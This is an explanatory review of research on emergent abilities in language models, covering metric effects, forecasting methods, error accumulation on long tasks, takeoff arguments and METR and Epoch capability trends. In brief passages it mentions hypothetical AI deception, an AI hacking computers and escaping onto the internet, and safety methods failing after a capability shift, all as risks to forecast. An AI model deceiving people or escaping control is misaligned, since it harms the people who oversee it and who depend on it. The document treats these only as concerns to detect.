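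Another objection to emergence is that the models tested are too far apart in size. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so even a gradual rise between the last two would look like a single leap. Wei granted that models closer in size might show a continuous rise, but argued that it would still be hard to predict, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where the rise will begin. He wrote that developers could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models with about a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute.

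Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post from December 2023, offers an analogy for how steady improvement can produce a sudden new ability. An athlete in training can jump a little higher each month, yet the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle quickly rises from almost zero to near certainty. A coach who measured jump height could predict this. However, the post argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that we often don't know how to divide a task into such steps until we have solved it. Without a measure comparable to jump height, even an exact forecast of a model's loss would not reveal which new tasks it could do.

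So the metric may cause a jump and still be the right one to use. The practical question is whether we can forecast the strict score from some measure that improves smoothly. Wei thought such a measure would be very valuable but had seen no substantial evidence of one.

### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

If strict metrics caused every jump, all jumps would disappear under continuous ones. Several experiments since 2024 have found some that do not.

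Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size, because size can be misleading. For example, LLaMA-13B had outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

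On eight of the datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Improvement then started suddenly but continued gradually. These four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which are broad exams, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

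Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier. That improvement need not reflect any knowledge of the answers, although it seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one random option averages 1.5. If it instead gave each option a probability of 25%, it would score 0.75, so it could halve its score just by becoming less sure of its guesses. Du and colleagues found that no model beat 0.75 before the threshold.

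Their result makes abilities more predictable in that, if we knew the threshold for a task, we could use a scaling law to estimate roughly what size of model would reach it. But the researchers found the threshold by training models beyond it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They did not try continuous metrics on the word problems. They also caution that larger models may not bring any new thresholds.

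Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly can also depend on the random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so their graphs don't show how much results vary between seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds on addition problems with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had largely failed. On a similar counting task, performance improved almost linearly with size for one seed and jumped sharply for another, even though the data and training settings were the same.

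The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A typical graph doesn't show this, because the most common result switches from a low score to a high one once success becomes more likely than failure. Zhao and colleagues found one real threshold in size. Models with fewer than three layers never learned to generalise, while models with three layers could. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

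To check whether exact match had produced the two groups, they replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The groups remained. They also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, then trained each resulting copy further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% was also statistically significant when measured by loss. With the same 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had no group near zero.

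The two MMLU results show that a single benchmark can have more than one threshold, for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues' failing models scored near zero because they did not produce a valid option, so the other models had learned mainly the format. Du and colleagues' models already scored 25% before their jump, which is no better than guessing. Du and colleagues attribute this threshold to the difficulty of the questions, since scores on an easier multiple-choice test with a similar format improved from the beginning.

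### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints (copies of a model at successive points in its training). The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers and then repeated it without the last number, which the model had to supply.

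The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the place in the text that the model needed to copy from. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint from just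 before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the model had performed poorly because its heads weren't attending to the right tokens.

Plotting probability can hide early progress, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold improvement but looks flat on a graph. In their experiments with artificial tasks, the researchers plotted the loss instead, which partly addresses this problem. In one task, each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits, and the model had to discover which. The loss stayed on long plateaus and dropped sharply each time the model worked out another output bit. When the researchers biased attention toward the right inputs, the model learned almost at once, without plateaus. Longer inputs made the search much harder, and with 32 bits the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except in the simplest cases.

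These sudden changes are compatible with a smooth scaling law. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at a different time, each one lowers the average loss slightly, and together the steps look like a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues regard their results as support for this picture, which others had proposed earlier. Occasionally a single skill affects the total loss enough to be visible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. In the models studied, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the total training loss showed a small bump in the same period.

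Baherwani and colleagues studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters, on elementary tasks. They followed individual models through training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The two findings are connected because a larger model is more likely to have made the jump by the time training ends. It is unknown whether complex abilities such as planning arrive in the same way.

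Larger models can also suddenly get worse at a task. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo3-32B simple addition and subtraction examples whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by the problem 68 − 60. A model that continued the pattern would answer 4, and one that did the arithmetic would answer 8. The model got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. The swings also appeared when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so strict scoring did not cause them.

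The prompts were designed to elicit a shortcut, and the model could presumably still do arithmetic but changed which of two methods it used. That difference can still affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues gave two checkpoints of a model, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, the same further training in mathematics. The earlier one then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the later one scored 29.8%.

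The experiments suggest that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. The metric accounts for GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic and LaMDA's on several multiple-choice tasks, but not for the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval, the split between successful and failed runs, or the abrupt learning of attention patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test many of the other abilities on Wei and colleagues' list in the same way, because those were reported in models that outsiders could not query, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla.

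### How well can we forecast a particular ability?

Forecasts could fail even if no ability ever appeared suddenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how test scores relate to pretraining loss. It counted a task as predictable if its results fell close to a straight line, if necessary after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss or the score. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

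They sorted the other 28 into five groups. As the loss fell, scores got worse on some tasks (inverse scaling) and changed direction on others (nonmonotonic). Some tasks had a trend with too much noise, and some had no trend. In the last group, breakthrough scaling, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, which is what people usually mean by emergence. Sudden jumps are therefore just one of several obstacles to forecasting.

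Small changes in the experiment can also alter the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure the loss matters too. On one task, models trained on one dataset appeared better than models trained on another at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

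The 39% figure comes from one collection of fairly small models and may differ for others. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, the result shows that we can't assume performance on a new task will follow a predictable trend just because the loss is predictable.

One promising method is to replace general loss with a measure tied to the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model. One example is whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the solution better than a weaker model does, so the measure can show progress while the test score is still zero. The paper computes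 80 such measures, which differ in what they record and how they weight each token, and chooses among them by how well they extrapolate within the early part of training.

They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. These were the typical errors, in percentage points:

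| Benchmark | Forecast from proxy measure | Forecast from loss | Forecast from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Using the proxy measures more than halved the average error, though they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. An average error of 2.4 points over an 18-fold extrapolation is a good result, and it partly answers Wei's complaint that nobody had predicted strict scores from smooth measures. But the forecast followed a single model through training and did not extend from small models to a larger one, which is what someone worried about the next generation of models needs. Patel and colleagues also did not forecast accuracy on difficult reasoning tests, although they found smooth trends in the proxy measures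 on such tests.

Another method predicts abilities that small models do not show at all. Barez and colleagues describe an "emergence law" that Snell and colleagues proposed in 2024. Training a model specifically on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measure how this shift depends on the amount of special training, then extrapolate to a model that has had none. Using only small models, they could predict whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times the compute. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about ten months.

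Random variation between training runs limits any such forecast, but perhaps less than Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of repeated runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. A developer who can afford only one large run cannot know in advance whether it will be an exception.

The attention patterns behind an ability sometimes form before the ability shows up in tests, so signs inside a model might give earlier warning. But nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective. Researchers identify the internal change that mattered after training ends, then look for it in the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that methods for predicting safety-relevant abilities before they appear remain underdeveloped.

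## If sudden abilities are an effect of the metric, is a fast takeoff ruled out?

Some people go beyond the metric explanation and conclude that takeoff will be slow. In its strongest form, their argument is that language models only seemed to gain abilities suddenly because harsh scoring rules hid their earlier progress, and that abilities grow smoothly with model size under fairer rules. On this view, developers will notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak and have plenty of time to respond.

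Stanford HAI reported Schaeffer and colleagues' work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and concluded that we need not worry about creating such a system by accident. Ng supported the argument with historical examples in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He wrote that people who had followed the language models BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 saw continuous progress long before ChatGPT surprised the public. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol also followed many years of gradual improvement in computer Go.

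The experiments suggest that the metric explains only some of the jumps. Even if it explained all of them, that would not rule out a fast takeoff, because Schaeffer and colleagues plotted scores against model size, not against time or effects in the world.

### When a near miss is worth nothing

A smoother metric doesn't show that the harsher one was wrong. The right choice depends on what somebody wants to do with the output:

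| Use | Value of an output that is 90% right |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | One false step can leave the theorem unproved |
| Running a program with nobody there to repair it | One error can crash it |
| Guessing a password | None |
| Translating a letter | The reader can follow most of it |
| Forecasting tomorrow's temperature | An error of one degree rarely matters |
| Drafting a report | An editor can correct the rest |

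Exact match suits all-or-nothing tasks such as proofs, unattended programs and passwords, while partial credit suits translations, forecasts and drafts. Some dangerous uses are also all-or-nothing. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one user remarked that we might be fine with an AI that could design up to 90% of a pathogen, but not with one that could design all of it. The share of the design the AI gets right could rise steadily for years, and most of the danger would still arrive at the end. The forum post *takes on takeoff* makes the general point that continuous changes in compute or loss can produce jumps in their effects.

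However, AI can become useful for all-or-nothing tasks such as proofs and programs well before it is reliable, provided that a person or computer checks its work. A programmer can repair a program that is nearly right. If a computer can check answers easily, a model can also keep trying. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Repairs and repeated attempts make a gradual rise in usefulness more likely, but only for tasks where checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm.

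### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Long tasks are all-or-nothing in a similar way, since one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what this implies for progress. They used the same formula as for exact-match scores, p^n, with steps in place of tokens. It assumes that every step has the same chance p of success, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The number of steps H that it can complete with a success rate of s is

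H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This gives the following task lengths, in steps:

| Error per step | Completed 50% of the time | Completed 80% of the time | Completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task the model completes half the time. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score from 99% to 99.5%, so the model would seem to have almost stopped improving. The length could double at regular intervals while the gains in accuracy shrank. For example, to complete 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

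The same formula can also support pessimism about language models. In a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that errors pile up as a model's output gets longer. He kept the error rate fixed and lengthened the task, whereas Sinha and colleagues lowered the error rate. The formula doesn't determine which of these better describes the future.

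This explanation also doesn't determine how fast progress will be. A model with an error rate of 0.5% per step succeeds in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a thousand-step task. If the error rate halves, the model succeeds 8% of the time. After a second halving it succeeds 29% of the time, and after a third, 54%. If each halving takes a year, the model goes from nearly useless to successful more often than not in three years. If each takes three months, the same change takes nine months. The underlying error falls smoothly in both cases, so correctly attributing the steep rise to strict scoring doesn't establish whether the rise will take months or years.

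Average loss on text is a poor guide to how quickly a model's mistakes on long tasks disappear. When compute grows fivefold a year, the loss halves only about once in nine years. If the error rate per step fell that slowly, the length of tasks that models can complete would also double about once in nine years. But in the measurements Ord used to analyze long tasks, the length doubled every seven months.

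### Do steps fail independently and at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of the formula on real tasks, using results on 170 tasks, mainly in software, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He measured each task by the time a person needs for it, rather than by its number of steps, and assumed that the AI had a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail.

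Under a constant hazard rate, each AI has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The constant-hazard model also predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%, and the length for 99% about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 59-minute tasks half the time, it predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, whereas METR measured 80% success at 15 minutes.

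Ord thought the fit good enough for a simple first model, but there were already signs of a mismatch. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, whereas a constant failure rate predicts three times. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where the prediction was about 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

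Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change during a task:

success rate = e^(−(t / c)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and c sets the overall scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and at about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong.

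The value of k affects how much a small improvement increases the achievable task length. Halving the hazard rate throughout a task makes the achievable length about three times as long if k is 0.6, but only about 40% longer if k is 2. So Hamilton's estimates, taken at face value, would mean that small gains increase the achievable length more than the simple formula implies.

But the hazard rate can appear to fall just because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The overall rate appears to be 5.5% per minute on short tasks but only 1.5% by 30 minutes, because at that length the AI fails nearly all the hard tasks and most of its successes are on easy ones. Yet the rate is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that we cannot tell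 such a mixture from a real fall in the hazard rate using curves like METR's.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the curve for two successes matches the curve for one success with all lengths halved. A rate that falls during tasks widens the gap between the curves, and a rate that rises narrows it. The test works even with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length.

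Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data release, comparisons between separately launched batches of runs suggested a rising rate. Results from the newer release were less stable. Three of five leading models showed a rise in the batch comparison, but none of ten did when the analysis used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people. A rising rate could mean that mistakes accumulate, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's result is a good reason not to rely on Hamilton's explanation, but it doesn't show that the rate is constant.

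Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly by controlling every step. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have completed 69 steps half the time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps.

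The researchers suspected that models copy the pattern of their own mistakes, so they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Increasing model size reduced the harm from a long record, but not the harm from errors in it. The errors were clearly not independent, since one mistake made the next more likely.

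Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six without writing out its reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. A change in training can alter how errors accumulate, and a forecast based on the old error pattern would not account for that change.

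Running totals are much simpler than real work, where an AI can often notice a mistake and undo it. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and half the time it can complete about 693 steps instead of 69. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat failed actions.

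The exact figures from the simple formula are therefore unreliable. Estimates differ most at the high reliability that much useful work requires. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a task length at 99% reliability only a twentieth of that given by METR's curve, although both fit the data about equally well. Better accuracy and better error correction can still greatly lengthen the tasks that AI completes, without any large jump in performance on single steps.

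### Does a sudden ability imply a sudden takeoff?

The opposite inference is based on the jumps that remain under continuous metrics. If one ability can appear without warning, perhaps AI as a whole could jump from below human level to far above it.

In this research, "sudden" usually describes a change between one model size and the next. The sizes in Google's PaLM family were about eight times apart. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an eightfold increase takes more than fifteen months. A jump on a graph of scores against compute may therefore be fairly slow in calendar time, and a smooth rise may happen quickly.

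The larger weakness is that a takeoff involves many abilities, and their jumps need not coincide. Suppose a thousand abilities each switch from absent to perfect at some amount of compute, with the switching points spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. If compute grew fivefold a year, a new ability would arrive about every three days. Each would appear suddenly, but the total would appear to rise in a straight line, much as many abrupt gains in small skills may add up to a smooth loss curve.

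Sudden gains in individual abilities would probably also have gradual effects, because most jobs require several abilities. AI that masters one may still be unable to do a job until it masters another. The missing ability differs between jobs, so the economy as a whole would not change all at once.

This averaging requires the switching points to be spread out, and they won't be if many abilities depend on the same underlying skill. Writing out intermediate steps may be one such skill. Wei notes that it makes small models worse than answering directly but makes large models much better, and it helps with many kinds of problem. *takes on takeoff* describes a more extreme possibility, in which a technique that never worked in small models starts working in large ones and changes how they reason. Its main concern is that safety methods developed before such a change would stop working after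 it. Those methods could fail even if AI took years to pull far ahead of humans.

The other condition is that the abilities matter about equally. A smooth average is weak evidence of a gradual takeoff if one ability in a thousand has far greater consequences than the rest, as the ability to improve AI might. So real jumps on individual tasks don't show that takeoff would be sudden without evidence that many abilities jump together or that one of them is decisive.

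### When does a smooth metric give advance warning?

Quanta Magazine (2024) summarised the arithmetic finding as showing that the ability to add is "gradual and predictable". The experiments show that it is gradual on the right metric, but predicting it also requires choosing that metric before seeing the results. Once the results are in, a suitable transformation can turn almost any rising curve into a straight line.

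This was the main dispute in the LessWrong discussion. A critic objected that researchers had picked metrics such as token edit distance after the jumps had occurred, and asked what anyone had successfully predicted with them since. A defender replied that partial credit is a natural idea, which researchers may have overlooked because people don't normally grade students that way. The defender also predicted that progress on most benchmarks would remain free of jumps if researchers kept using those metrics. That is a fair test, and passing it would be much stronger evidence than smoothing another curve after the fact.

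Even an accurate forecast of a smooth metric may not show when a model will gain a particular ability. The writer Gwern, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, illustrated this with an imaginary conversation in which a forecaster can extend the loss curve as far as anyone likes but can't say at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. Gwern also disputes the kind of lesson that Ng takes from AlphaGo, arguing that the older search methods had stagnated and the trend in Go continued only because somebody found a new method. Schaeffer returned to the problem as lead author of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which contrasts the predictability of loss with the much less conclusive research on specific abilities.

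The critique is useful in practice, though, where a suitable measure exists in advance. Suppose developers want early warning of a model that can complete the thousand-step task, and the current model succeeds in 0.7% of attempts. A test with 50 attempts will most likely show no successes, and the ability will seem absent. A test with 1,000 attempts will show about seven. If the developers can also score individual steps, they can measure the error rate per step directly, track it from one model to the next and estimate when a model will be able to complete the whole task.

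One commenter thought this should give hope to people who want to detect deception and other dangerous abilities. They suggested looking for continuous measures, using larger test sets and testing more large models, but expected good measures to be hard to design. Deception, which Ng was confident we would see coming, is much harder to measure than arithmetic because it has no agreed list of steps to score.

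## Do benchmark trends show how fast AI is improving?

A loss curve has no time axis, and most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years or even months. People therefore mostly cite two longer series for the pace of AI progress. METR's time horizon expresses AI ability in hours of human work, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale.

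### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, took seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, took eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The researchers estimated the length of tasks for which they had no human times.

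Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, separately for each model:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% success rate whatever β is, so h is the time horizon. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks.

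A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

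Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The line has the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The main estimates are:

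| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 207 days |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days |
| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
| Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update, new tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in about eighteen months at the slower rate and in nine or ten at the faster one.

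The estimates in the table cover different periods and different tasks, so they are not good evidence of a steady acceleration. November's 110 days looks like a speed-up next to January's 131 and a slowdown next to January's 89. It is safer to conclude that horizons have grown considerably faster since 2023 or 2024 than over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

The second and third rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two lines don't use exactly the same models, but METR attributes the change mainly to the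 tasks.

The difference compounds over time. A doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100 over three years, while one of 131 days multiplies it by about 330. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but also that their difficulty is distributed slightly differently, which slightly changes the trend. No set of tasks is uniquely correct, so a forecast should allow for uncertainty from the choice of tasks as well as statistical error.

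### Why the error grows near the top of a test

When a model passes nearly every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated this length for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Two weeks later, METR removed a term in its statistical model that had made all the fitted curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to 12 hours.

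In a review of its own method, METR (2026) showed how much that estimate still depended on reasonable choices:

- **The tasks.** Leaving out the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks.
- **The shape of the curve.** Other plausible curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.
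- **The human times.** The "true" length of a task could easily differ from one person's time by a factor of three, or from a researcher's estimate by a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve slope more gently, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

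METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and no task was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November figure of 27 hours comes from a newer set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier measurements.

The doubling time is usually more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) by rerunning the analysis with different treatments of the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed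 by more than 10%.

This reassurance applies only to errors that affect short and long tasks alike. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, for example, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

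Time horizons need human times for every task. The ECI needs only benchmark scores, and it can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted *C*, *D* and *a* to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

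Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B is harder, and both have a steepness of 1. An old model scores 73% on A, so its capability is 1. A newer model scores 88% on A, which gives it a capability of 2, and 27% on B, which gives B a difficulty of 3. If a third model scores 50% on B, its capability is 3, two units above the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

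The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its published index, according to an appendix to *Frontier Lag* (2026). On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best available model's score rose by about 0.55 units a year.

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily with either. The straight line over time is therefore a real finding, given the assumed curve. Leaving compute out of the fit also let Ho and colleagues compare capability with training compute afterwards. When a later model reaches the same capability with less compute, the reduction measures the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Their estimates of how fast this efficiency grew were somewhat higher than earlier estimates.

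The ECI and the time horizon largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a gain of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. But the two measures aren't fully independent, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

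People also use this relationship to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such estimates, at 80% reliability, are 33 times what OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times what Google reports.

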